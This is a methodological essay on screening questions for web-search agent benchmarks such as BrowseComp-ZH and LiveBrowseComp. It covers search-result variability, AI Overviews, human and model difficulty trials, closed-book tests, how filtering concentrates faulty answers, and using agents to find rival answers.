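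The choice of retriever still matters when an agent can search repeatedly. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with the largest Qwen3 retriever, which also needed slightly fewer searches per question (21.7 against 23.2). The same change raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker agent, from 14.3% to 36.8%. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, but that figure is only loosely comparable because the documents were different.

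BM25's recall was only 1.4% with the full question as the query, yet GPT-5 scored 55.9%, so the agent's own queries probably worked much better. Some of the score came from memory, since GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions without searching. Much of the rest must have come from shorter, better-aimed queries and from following up on what they returned. This is a strong reason not to rely on the question text alone when screening with a word-matching engine.

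Search companies don't disclose how their engines rank pages, so a tester cannot tell how much Google or Bing relies on matching words versus meaning. The screen's result holds for the search tool tested. If a benchmark's users will run embedding retrievers on a fixed corpus, its authors should repeat the screen with that kind of retriever on that corpus.

### Results that change with time and place

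Even on one engine, the results for a query change over time. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their English queries about two months apart in 2025 and measured the Jaccard similarity of the results, which is the number of links two lists share divided by the number of distinct links across both. For Google's ordinary results, it was 45%. If each list has ten links, about six stayed and four were replaced. An answer that was absent in July could easily have been on the first page by September.

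Location made less difference in the same study. Results from the United States and Germany differed only slightly, but the study used only English queries and compared only those two countries. Results might well vary more by location for a local subject searched in a local language.

Search engines that write their answers with a language model are less stable. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly to each of several such engines on the same day and compared the sources cited. The average Jaccard similarity between runs was 0.32 to 0.43, about the same as from one day to the next. Changes on the web cannot explain much of the variation within a day, so most of it probably comes from randomness in the systems.

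Because search results vary from day to day, a writer who keeps retesting a question may eventually get a pass by chance. If a search reveals the answer on 80% of days, a single screen would wrongly pass the question 20% of the time. A writer who tests it on five separate days, making only trivial changes, has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. The record should therefore include every attempt, and a failure on any day should count until the writer has changed the clue responsible. Running the screen on two days and rejecting a question that fails on either would catch 96% of such questions.

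### AI-written summaries on results pages

Many search results pages now show an answer written by a language model, such as Google's AI Overview, above the links. A search test designed for ranked lists therefore needs a rule for handling these answers.

How often these summaries appear depends heavily on the query. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026. Only 13.7% produced an Overview, but the rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 58.1% for those with six or more words. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found the same tendency in searches from March 2025. A tester who pastes in a whole benchmark question is therefore much more likely to get a summary than one who types two keywords.

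Other sets of queries give far higher rates. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy produced an Overview, and 32.5% produced a *featured snippet*, a passage that Google lifts from a web page and displays as an answer. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) covers two of BrowseComp-ZH's three engines and reports summaries for 97.6% of Chinese queries on Google and 82.0% on Baidu. For English queries, the rates were 97.0% on Google and 4.0% on Baidu. Anyone who repeats the BrowseComp-ZH screen today will probably see summaries on most of the results pages.

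A summary can reveal an answer that the links below it do not. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same search. Kirsten and colleagues found that 27% of the cited domains in their tests were outside the top 100 results. Checking the first three pages of links may therefore miss material that a summary uses.

The summary may also be wrong, or different a few minutes later. Xu and colleagues split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them, though some of those claims may still be true. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that allow only "yes", "no" or a mixed answer, and the answer changed within five minutes for between 11% and 17% of the Overviews. In one case, the answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes.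 If one summary lacks the right answer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the next one will lack it too.

These studies mostly used everyday searches, so they show less clearly whether summaries can answer questions with several steps. BrowseComp-ZH provides an indirect comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that three AI search products that searched once per question scored 7.6% to 12.2%, while three that searched in several rounds scored 22.6% to 42.9%. A summary based on one round of searching would presumably have scored about as low as the first three.

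The products in that comparison date from early 2025, and current models are much stronger. DeepSeek, one of the three products that searched once, scored 7.6% partly because writers had revised any draft question that it and GPT-4o both solved consistently with web access. Testers should therefore expect today's summaries to solve more questions than these scores suggest.

A workable rule is to record the search engine's AI summary separately from the links, and to fail a question if the summary gives the reference answer with a source that supports it. In that case, an automated system needed only one query to find and read the evidence. Some agents never receive such summaries (the search tool in *LiveBrowseComp*, for example, returned only links and snippets), but they could reach the same pages. Testers also need to hide or ignore summaries in any human trial that forbids language models,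 as BrowseComp-ZH's ten-minute trial did.

### Solvers who search more than the tester did

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how well a tester searches and what the tester already knows. Their writers' checks included nine pages of search results, yet other annotators solved 76 of the 480 drafts that passed (16%) within ten minutes. Some of those solutions probably took several searches, so not all of them were failures of the keyword screen. *LiveBrowseComp* reduces the differences between writers by first requiring each to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions using only web search.

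Agents widen the gap because they try far more queries than any screen. GPT-5 made more than 20 per question, and agents in *LiveBrowseComp* could take up to 250 steps. Suppose each reasonable query has a 5% chance of revealing the answer by itself, independently of the others. Five queries would then reveal it 23% of the time, and 22 queries 68% of the time. Real queries overlap, so the true difference is probably smaller. But a question can pass an honest five-query screen and still be answered by one lucky query among the dozens an agent makes, without the step-by-step searching the writer had in mind.

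Some agents need very few searches. Chen and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-120B at its lowest reasoning setting, where it averaged 2.2 searches per question. It correctly answered 24.9% of the BrowseComp questions with the largest Qwen3 retriever and 9.5% with BM25. Memory explains little of this, since the same model at its highest setting answered only 3.1% without searching. The average covers all the questions, so the ones it solved may have taken more searches, and the small corpus made the answers easier to find. Even so, a model at its lowest reasoning setting, with a good retriever, solved about a quarter of the questions, which people had already screened by hand.

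## Testing difficulty on people and on models

To catch easy drafts that pass the keyword screen, benchmark teams have people and models attempt each one from start to finish. Drafts with wrong reference answers also tend to survive these trials, because a solver is very unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

### Timed human trials

In a ten-minute trial, Zhou and colleagues had the BrowseComp-ZH question writers try to solve each other's questions, using search engines but no language models. The trial removed 76 of the 480 drafts.

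*LiveBrowseComp* uses a stricter test, in which three people who neither wrote the question nor checked its answer each spend up to 30 minutes trying to answer it using only web search. The team drops the question if any of them solves it. Each person records the pages visited and the time spent, and a fourth person compares the three records and settles disagreements.

The two extra solvers may matter as much as the extra minutes. Suppose each solver has a 20% chance of finding the answer in the time allowed, independently of the others. A draft question would then pass a trial with one solver 80% of the time and a trial with three solvers 51% of the time.

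A question that passes the LiveBrowseComp trial takes up to 90 minutes of solvers' time, so the 335 questions in the finished benchmark took up to about 500 hours, not counting the drafts that failed. At the reported pay of about $9.60 an hour, that comes to up to about $4,800. A two-hour limit would have cost four times as much.

Teams differ on whether human testers may use the AI-written summaries on search results pages. For *GISA*, a benchmark of 373 search tasks, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told the people who recorded the reference searches to ignore the summaries. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) measured how long people take to answer search questions and let them read the answer straight from the summary. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that gave its human solvers an hour per question, barred AI assistants altogether. A ban makes sense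 for measuring unaided human searching, but it makes a trial meant to find easy draft questions more lenient, because a draft that a summary answers at once can still pass. A team that keeps the ban needs to catch those drafts in the keyword screen or the model trial.

### What a time limit can show

When a person solves a draft question, the team learns that the question is too easy. The solution is also good evidence that the reference answer fits, because someone who didn't know the answer reached it from the question alone.

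The team learns much less when a solver fails to answer a draft question than when the solver succeeds. If a solver has a 10% chance of finding the answer in any ten-minute stretch, the question will go unsolved in 90% of ten-minute trials, but the same solver would answer it within an hour 47% of the time. A short time limit removes questions that take minutes, but it cannot show that the remaining questions take hours.

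*LiveBrowseComp* also reports a longer trial, separate from the screening, in which a new group of people worked on questions from both LiveBrowseComp and the original BrowseComp. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar times. This supports what the trial was meant to show, that the two sets are about equally hard to search, so that agents' lower scores on the new one would reflect missing knowledge and not harder questions. The trial is little help in judging whether the questions are sound, because people failed on about 70% of both sets, and they could have failed either because an answer was well hidden or because it was wrong.

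Questions that are hard for people may not be hard for agents. Lee and colleagues gave 60 finished K-BrowseComp questions to four native Korean speakers, with one 30-minute attempt per question and no language models. The speakers solved 9, answered 7 incorrectly and ran out of time on 44. GPT-5.5, limited to ten searches per question, solved 26 of the same 60. The gap was widest on the 30 human-written questions, of which the speakers solved 1 and GPT-5.5 solved 15.

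Seven of the 16 answers people gave differed from the reference answer. These seven are worth rechecking, because some may have met every constraint. A trial that records only "solved" or "not solved", as the LiveBrowseComp task sheet does in its result line, can lose this information. Writing the answer down and passing it to whoever checks for rival answers takes almost no effort.

### Trials with search-enabled models

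The BrowseComp-ZH writers had to revise a draft only if GPT-4o and DeepSeek, both with web search, consistently found the answer with minimal effort, so a question that only one of them solved could stay unchanged. The writers judged for themselves what counted as "consistently" and "minimal effort", so another team could not repeat the check exactly.

A repeatable rule would name the model versions, the search tool, the search budget, the number of attempts, and the number of successes that triggers a revision. *When Search Agents Should Ask* sets some of these in its trial prompt. The model may make at most 25 searches and page visits, may not ask for clarification, and must give one final answer. The number of attempts matters because a question that a model solves half the time has a 50% chance of going unsolved in one attempt, but only about a 6% chance of going unsolved in four.

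Lee and colleagues used a stricter filter for a separate set of 100 questions written by an AI agent. They kept a question only if GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both with web search, failed to answer it. At least one of the two models could solve 66 of the 268 candidates, and 100 candidates passed this and the other filters. GPT-5.5 later scored 26% on those 100. The team reports no score for GPT-5.4 mini because the questions were chosen for its failures, so the result would be unfair.

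Other models can also score lower if they resemble the one used for filtering. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four older language-understanding test sets with 18 different models. A tested model built on the same base as the filtering model nearly always fell several places in the ranking, and never rose. They suggest that filtering with several different models may spread this penalty more evenly, though it takes more computation.

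Model trials also go out of date. In April 2025, the best system on BrowseComp-ZH was OpenAI's Deep Research, at 42.9%. By May 2026, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 averaged 79.2% on the same questions in the *LiveBrowseComp* tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 74.6%. The fact that GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek product once struggled with a question is now almost no evidence of its difficulty.

### The closed-book test

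A question can be easy for a model that already knows the answer, even if the answer appears on no search results page. Only the closed-book test, with the search tools off, can detect this, because a trial with search on doesn't show whether the model needed its searches.

All the BrowseComp-ZH questions had passed the keyword screen and the human trial. In the first results, from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 still answered 23.2% of them correctly without any web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.3% and OpenAI's o1 29.1%. Of the nine search products and modes that Zhou and colleagues tested, only Deep Research beat o1.

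DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% without search and 7.6% with it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode correct answers the model already had. The screening against DeepSeek may explain part of the drop, but an experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* supports their explanation. The team took a fixed corpus for BrowseComp questions, deleted every document that supported an answer and left the search tool running. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% when they could search the remaining documents. Search can therefore lower a model's score below its closed-book score.

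The same team ran closed-book tests on four established benchmarks: BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, a set of tasks for general AI assistants. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9% over 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 got the highest score, on BrowseComp-ZH, and MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp. On LiveBrowseComp's questions, every model scored below 2%.

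### Reading a pass@4 score

These 2026 figures are *pass@4* scores. Pass@4 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one of four independent attempts. If a model has probability *p* of answering a particular question correctly on each attempt, that question counts as solved with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

A question that the model gets right only 20% of the time therefore counts as solved 59% of the time.

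Kimi K2.6's score of 62.0% is compatible with a single-attempt accuracy anywhere from 21.5% to 62.0%. The accuracy is 21.5% if the model has the same chance of success on every question, and 62.0% if it always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. For MiniMax M2.5 on BrowseComp, the range is 13.7% to 44.5%. DeepSeek-R1's 23.2% is single-attempt accuracy, so comparing it directly with 62.0% exaggerates the newer model's advantage.

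Measuring what search adds also requires the same metric with and without tools. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 60.4% on BrowseComp over four attempts with tools, and its pass@4 without tools was 44.5%. The difference is 15.9 points, but it compares an average with a pass@4 score, which counts a question as solved if any of the four attempts is correct. *LiveBrowseComp* uses pass@4 for both and reports a gain of 28.5 points.

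Four attempts also make a lucky correct answer more likely, particularly since the closed-book prompt tells models to make an educated guess when unsure. If the answer is one of ten equally plausible years, four independent random guesses will include it 34% of the time. Requiring at least two correct attempts out of four cuts this to 5%.

### Memorised items and broad knowledge

A model can pass a closed-book test in two ways. It may have memorised the item from a web page in its training data that contained the question and its answer. Or it may never have seen the question but know enough to work out the answer. For the television question, such a model would know the casts of many Chinese dramas and the actors' biographies, and could match them to the clues.

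*LiveBrowseComp* stresses that a correct closed-book answer does not prove memorisation, since the model may be drawing on broad knowledge. The usual check for memorised items looks for text shared by the benchmark and the training data, so it cannot detect broad knowledge. Keeping the questions private or rewording them helps against memorised copies, but the writer has to counter broad knowledge by choosing facts that models are unlikely to have learned, which is why LiveBrowseComp relies on recent events.

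A test on medical exam questions suggests that memorisation does not fully explain models' high scores. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the missing question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, but their accuracy remained high on the questions they could not reconstruct. The method is only a rough guide to memorisation, since a model may infer a question from unusual options without having seen it. Short-answer items have no options, so a tester would need to show the model some other fragment, such as the first half of the question.

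When a model answers a question correctly without searching, timing helps to show why. If the question hasn't been published, the model almost certainly relied on broad knowledge or luck. After publication, it may instead have seen the question in training. Either cause makes a search score less valid, because the model gets credit without finding anything.

### Choosing a closed-book rule

For GISA, Zhu and colleagues put every question to DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and web search switched off, and excluded any it answered perfectly. This filter probably keeps many questions whose answers the model already knows. With reasoning off, a model misses some questions it could otherwise answer. On BrowseComp-ZH, for example, Qwen3-235B scored 8.0% without reasoning and 13.2% with it. A single error also keeps a question in GISA, where 253 of the 373 answers are tables, with 46 entries on average.

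*RECON* (2026), which tests how well agents remember long documents, screened its questions with three models from two families. The models could decline to answer, and the team removed a question only if more than one model gave the correct answer. This removed 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%). The prompt in *When Search Agents Should Ask* instead forbids the model to say that it cannot determine the answer and instructs it to give a best guess with a confidence rating.

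Requiring models to guess is safer than letting them abstain. A lucky guess may lead the team to discard a good question, but if a model abstains, the team may keep a question that the model could answer correctly when it is scored later. A sensible test would use several recent models with reasoning on, require an answer, and remove a question if any one model gets it right in at least two of four attempts.

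The test needs no search calls, so it can come early. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) runs it before testing whether a search on the whole question finds the answer. The team then requires that a targeted query without the answer in it can find the evidence for each step. This requirement excludes questions that resist search only because the evidence isn't there.

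### How filtering concentrates errors

Trials of this kind remove questions that somebody solved. A question with a wrong reference answer looks unsolved even when the solver gets it right, because the solver's answer doesn't match the reference. As a team removes sound questions, those with wrong reference answers make up a larger share of what remains.

Suppose a team has 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them (5%) have wrong reference answers. Models solve 60% of the 950 sound drafts, and the team discards those 570. That leaves 380 sound drafts and all 50 wrong ones, so about 12% of the survivors are wrong. If the models are strong enough to solve 90% of the sound drafts, only 95 sound ones remain, and about 34% of the survivors are wrong. In general, if a share *e* of the drafts is wrong and models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the share of wrong items among the survivors is

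*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

| Sound drafts that models solve | Survivors out of 1,000 | Wrong survivors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 60% | 430 | 50 | 12% |
| 80% | 240 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 50 | 51% |

The writers in this example are equally careful in every row, so the benchmark gets worse only because the models improve. Giving each model more attempts has the same effect, because it raises the share of sound drafts that the models solve at least once.

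Removing the drafts that people solve in short trials raises the share of wrong drafts much less, because people solve few of them. If 5% of the 480 BrowseComp-ZH drafts had been wrong, removing the 76 that people solved would have raised the share only to 5.9%.

The calculation assumes that a model always fails an item whose reference answer is wrong. But a model sometimes gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because it relies on the same mistaken web page as the writer or has memorised the published item. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that several older benchmarks, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, contained more faulty questions than the number of questions that frontier models were marked wrong on. The models must therefore have matched the reference answer on some of the faulty questions.

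Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which covers models that read images, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the questions were shuffled. Accidental matches are probably rarer on short-answer questions, which allow many more wrong answers.

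If models match the reference answer on a share *w* of the wrong items, the formula becomes

*e*(1 − *w*) / (*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

If models match 20% of wrong answers (*w*) and solve 90% of sound questions (*s*), about 30% of the questions that survive the filter have wrong answers, compared with 34% in the earlier calculation. Filtering still raises the share of errors as long as models match wrong answers less often than they solve sound questions.

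Items with a rival answer fall in between. Suppose 5% of drafts have one rival answer that is as easy to find as the reference answer, and the rest are sound. Models find a valid answer 90% of the time, but when a draft has a rival answer, only half of those valid answers match the reference. So 55% of the drafts with a rival answer survive, compared with 10% of the sound ones, and they make up about 22% of the surviving drafts.

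### Evidence from earlier benchmarks

Phang and colleagues observed this pattern in 2021. In two of the test sets they filtered, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and five people had labelled each example. The method trained many simple classifiers on what the filtering model had learned and removed the examples that the classifiers usually got right. With stronger filtering models, the labellers agreed less on the examples that remained. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

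Low agreement does not necessarily mean error, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the examples that survived filtering were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They found that the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and they note that the comparison comes to depend on the most disputed examples. Combining several filtering models would not solve this, because agreement dropped with all of them.

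The medical benchmarks provide more direct evidence. After twelve models had answered 3,076 questions, Nananukul and Kejriwal used another model to audit the reference answers for three groups of those questions.

| Group | Questions | Flagged after second review | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models correct | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 13% |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 | 61% |

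Of the 65 flagged questions that every model missed, 18 had a wrong reference answer, 1 had an outdated one, 22 had a defensible alternative answer, and 24 were ambiguous. A team that kept only the questions all twelve models failed would therefore end up with mostly suspect questions, chiefly because many have more than one reasonable answer. However, the auditor was itself a model and may have been biased toward other models' answers. Clinicians have yet to review the questions.

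Similarly, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases that human experts audited across six benchmarks. Experts have also audited Humanity's Last Exam, which likewise screened out questions that models could answer.

Medical and physics questions differ from search questions, so these percentages may not carry over. But the mechanism requires only some faulty items and solvers good enough to remove most of the sound ones. In BrowseComp-ZH, 28% of draft questions turned out to have more than one answer, which suggests that faulty items are common, and recent scores show that solvers are now good enough.

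### Keeping the difficulty without the errors

The most direct remedy is to review by hand the questions that survive the filtering. In the example with 1,000 drafts and models that solve 90%, suppose reviewers catch four out of five wrong reference answers. Reviewing only the 145 surviving questions leaves 10 wrong items among 105, the same result as reviewing all 1,000 drafts before the filtering, with about a seventh of the work.

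*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions. The team then sent experts the 20 questions that the fewest models had solved and 20 that every model had solved. The experts' review led to 2 questions being removed and 19 revised, and the team left all 21 out of the scoring. Including solved questions is a useful control, because reviewers who see only questions that models failed may start to expect faults.

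Another approach is to require evidence that an unsolved question can be solved. For their AI-written set, Lee and colleagues gave a separate model each question with its full source page, and kept the question only if the model recovered the reference answer. They also required a specific explanation for each failure by the filtering models, such as misreading a table or losing track of a constraint. These checks catch answers that the source page doesn't support, but they don't show that the page is right or that no other answer fits.

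A team can also require that a strong agent solve each question at least once. If flawed questions are always scored as failures, any question that a strong agent solves even once cannot be flawed. The team would then keep questions that strong agents solve occasionally and discard those they never solve. The discarded questions would include the hardest sound ones, so agents would reach the top of the benchmark sooner.

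Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule for choosing search questions to train a model. The company kept a question if a strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeded. The first condition guarantees that the strong model sometimes solved the question. The second admits questions that neither model solved, including faulty ones, so the company relies on other filters for these. In one filter, a model reads the question and the reference answer and judges whether the answer is valid.

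Reflection AI also treats it as a warning when the weak model solves a question more often than the strong one, since the reference answer may be plausible but incorrect. *Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, applies this idea to a whole benchmark. It usually estimates each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply success on each question rises with ability, so it can reveal questions on which stronger test-takers do worse.

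*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) applied the method to existing benchmarks and found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The method is less useful for a question that every model fails, because there is no pattern of successes to analyse.

When every model misses a question, their answers are the best clue to whether the reference answer is wrong. In the medical audit, all twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. The auditor upheld a complaint about 59 of the 94, and in 45 cases its own answer matched the models'. It found no fault with the reference answer on the other 35. Agreement among models is therefore a good reason to check the reference answer, but not to accept the models' answer without checking.

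## Using AI agents to look for other correct answers

Benchmark teams can run proposer agents on every draft question and have verifier agents check the answers they propose, without waiting for scored models to disagree with a reference answer.

### Why agents suit the task

Checking every possible answer to a question is rarely practical, but finding just one other correct answer proves that the question is flawed. Agents can therefore be useful even if most of the answers they propose are wrong, because the only loss from a wrong answer is the time spent checking it.

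That time is usually short because these questions are designed to be easier to check than to solve. Zhu and colleagues, who built the search agent Marco DeepResearch, cite earlier work in which models checked answers to hard search questions fairly reliably but struggled to find those answers.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash that started over whenever its record of the search grew too long, and it answered 67.1% of BrowseComp questions correctly. When they added a step that judged whether an answer met every condition before the agent committed to it, the score rose to 72.9%.

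In *A²Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that most alternative answers proposed by search models failed an evidence check. They ran five search models 16 times each on 49,938 questions from three older question sets, including multi-step questions in the style of HotpotQA. After they removed duplicates and answers that matched the reference, 208,829 candidates remained. Four stronger models then voted on whether the evidence supported each candidate, and 19,529 (9%) passed. Those that passed still gave a second answer to 19.0% of all the questions, and to 27.6% of those in MuSiQue, one of the multi-step sets.

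### Three protocols

For BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou and colleagues ran five systems on the 404 draft questions that had passed the difficulty checks. They chose OpenAI's Deep Research and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Perplexity, and ByteDance's Doubao in its deep-reasoning mode because these performed best on the same drafts. Each system wrote out its reasoning and an answer. Annotators then rejected any draft for which an answer other than the reference met every constraint. They rejected 115 drafts (28%), more than the timed human trial had removed.

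The published results list o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without web access. If they also had no access when proposing other answers, they could suggest only answers learned in training, and the other three systems did all the searching.

*LiveBrowseComp* uses more runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each attempted every question eight times with search tools, producing up to 32 answers per question. Verifiers checked every distinct answer, and the team dropped a question if any answer besides the reference met all the constraints. The sample task sheet for the short-film question lists three other titles, *The Diaspora Project*, *Zero Based* and *Homecoming*, which all look like guesses based on the question's wording.

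Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, have an agent attack the reference answer directly. They adapted 423 questions from four existing benchmarks to a fixed corpus of 553 million web documents. The October 2026 version of their procedure looks for other answers in two stages:

1. An *auditor* agent splits the question into constraints and searches for alternatives. It looks for documents that list possible answers, searches for known candidates by name, and searches for descriptions of the category. It inspects the top 50 results for each query.
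2. If the question passes, an independent *hunter* agent looks for rival answers, missing or wrongly included members of a set, conflicting values and other ways to read the question. It can request up to 50 results per query and rephrase its searches. It may also use the live web for leads, but only documents in the corpus count as evidence.

A separate agent then checks the hunter's findings, and a human author reviews the case. Two hunters work on each question that requires a calculation over a set or whose reference answer the team has changed. One looks for documents that list the possible answers and the other searches for candidates by name, so the second is more likely to find something the first missed.

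An ambiguous question can make the reference answer incomplete, just as an overlooked fact can. One question asks for basketball players drafted by NBA teams from 2015 to 2024 who were born in the first week of August and averaged more than 15 points per game "in a season". The team's review found that Sasha Vezenkov qualifies because of a season in the EuroLeague, a European competition. The reference list omitted him because it covered only NBA seasons.

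| | BrowseComp-ZH | LiveBrowseComp | CMASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers | Five systems | Four models | An auditor and one or two hunters |
| Answers or searches per question | One answer from each system | Eight answers from each model | One search by each agent, repeated after any repair |
| Task | Solve the question | Solve the question | Find fault with the reference answer |
| Sources | The web or the model's memory | The web | A fixed corpus, with the web for leads |
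| If a rival is confirmed | Reject the question | Reject the question | Allow one repair, then reject the question if another is confirmed |

### The same method in training pipelines

Developers who train search agents need many questions with one correct answer, so they use similar methods with less human checking. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open Chinese model, describes one such pipeline. An agent explores little-known subjects on the web and writes questions with answers. Several other agents, with different versions of the model and different instructions, then try to answer each question. A verification agent with search tools checks all the answers in several passes. It keeps a question only if the first agent's answer is correct and every answer from the other agents is "verifiably incorrect".

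Taken literally, this rule also discards any question that a proposer solved, because a candidate that matches a correct reference answer can't be incorrect. It removes easy questions as well as ambiguous ones. Keeping only unsolved questions would normally increase the share with wrong reference answers, so the separate check of the reference answer is essential.

*REDSearcher* does the opposite and keeps only solved questions. One strong agent tries each question several times, and the question stays if at least one attempt gives the reference answer. This ensures that the question can be solved, but the pipeline's filter for alternative answers relies on the same agent.

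Zhu and colleagues use both approaches in different parts of their training data. For questions built from a knowledge graph, an agent called the Attacker knows the target and looks for rival answers. For questions built from web pages, a separate agent tries to solve each question before a final check for other valid answers.

### Solving the question or attacking the answer

An agent that solves the question from scratch usually stops after one answer, and Zhu and colleagues note that agents tend to accept the first plausible one. If the question has a second correct answer that is harder to find than the reference answer, most successful runs will return the reference and won't show that the second exists. Suppose an agent finds a correct answer in 60% of its runs and reaches the reference first in 90% of those. It then returns the second answer in only 6% of all runs. In 54%, it stops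 at the reference, even though it may have been close to finding the second answer.

A hunter can set the reference answer aside and keep searching, but it can also use that answer as a clue. For example, if the answer is *Love of Parents*, it can look for other dramas with the same actors, which are especially likely to meet the same constraints. An agent solving the question from scratch would have no particular reason to look there.

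But giving the hunter the reference answer can also limit its search. It may interpret an ambiguous clue the way the writer did because that reading leads to the given answer. An agent without the answer may read "six years later" differently and reach another drama. A hunter told to find fault may also interpret the constraints too loosely to make a weak candidate fit, so its proposals need careful checking.

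The two methods complement each other. A team could first have several models solve the question independently, then give all their answers to a hunter and ask it for a correct answer that isn't among them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues partly do this by having the auditor work out the constraints from the question's wording before the hunter begins.

### When to stop, and how many runs must agree

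A team that plans to reject any ambiguous question can stop at the first confirmed rival, but one that plans to repair the question should keep searching, because the new wording has to exclude every rival. If three other dramas fit the television question and the team finds only one, a new constraint that excludes it may still allow the other two. In the Marco DeepResearch pipeline, the Attacker therefore searches again after each new constraint.

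Zhang and colleagues also need to continue searching after finding one alternative answer, but for a different reason. They keep the question and add every confirmed alternative to its list of accepted answers, so any correct answer they miss is still marked wrong when they train a model on that question.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, use a stricter standard for calling a question ambiguous. Their benchmark has 800 questions that AI agents wrote from recent web pages. Six models answer each question three times, and the team discards the question as ambiguous only if more than 80% of the 18 answers (at least 15) match each other but differ from the reference answer.

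This rule misses most ordinary rival answers. Suppose a question has two valid answers that are equally easy to find, so each has a 50% chance of appearing in any given run. The chance that 15 or more of the 18 runs return the rival is only about 0.4%. Even a rival that has an 80% chance of appearing in each run would trigger the rule only half the time.

The rule is better at detecting wrong reference answers, since strong models may all reach the right answer. It can also discard a sound question if the models all make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues later had people review 400 of the questions, but the reviewers checked each question against its recorded evidence instead of searching for other answers.

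Under the LiveBrowseComp rule, a rival that appears in just one of the 32 answers is enough to remove the question if the verifiers confirm it. This catches many more rivals but takes more human work. If checking a candidate takes ten minutes, each verifier would need half an hour to check the three other titles for the short-film question. Three people check every question independently, so the total would be 90 minutes, the same as for the three 30-minute attempts in the difficulty trial.

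### How many runs are enough

If a rival has a probability *p* of appearing in any one run, and the runs are independent, then all *n* runs miss it with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this to the number of answers per question in BrowseComp-ZH and LiveBrowseComp.

| Chance of finding the rival in one run | All 5 runs miss it | All 32 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 72% |
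| 5% | 77% | 19% |
| 10% | 59% | 3% |
| 20% | 33% | 0.1% |

If a rival answer appears in 5% of runs, a team will miss it 77% of the time with five runs and 19% of the time with 32. The team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

In the earlier television example, a question with three constraints had a 15% chance of having at least one other correct answer. If each run has a 5% chance of finding another correct answer when one exists, five runs that find nothing reduce the risk only to about 12%, and 32 such runs reduce it to about 3%.

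A 5% chance per run of finding another correct answer is realistic for hard questions. On LoHoSearch, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from Wikipedia links, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the reference answer in about 9% of single attempts. An equally well-hidden alternative would presumably be about as hard to find. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is unique when the question is harder for agents.

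How often a proposer finds the reference answer gives a rough idea of how well it could find a rival. On the finished BrowseComp-ZH benchmark, the five proposers' scores ranged from 42.9% for Deep Research to 22.6% for Perplexity. Suppose each system had the same chance of finding a particular rival, independently of the others. All five would then miss it with probability

0.571 × 0.709 × 0.727 × 0.740 × 0.774 ≈ 0.17.

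The true figure could be higher, because a system that reaches the reference first may stop before finding the rival.

### Shared blind spots

The calculation also assumes that the systems fail independently, but the same rival may be hard for all of them to find. If the four weaker systems found only rivals that Deep Research also found, all five would miss a rival 57% of the time instead of 17%.

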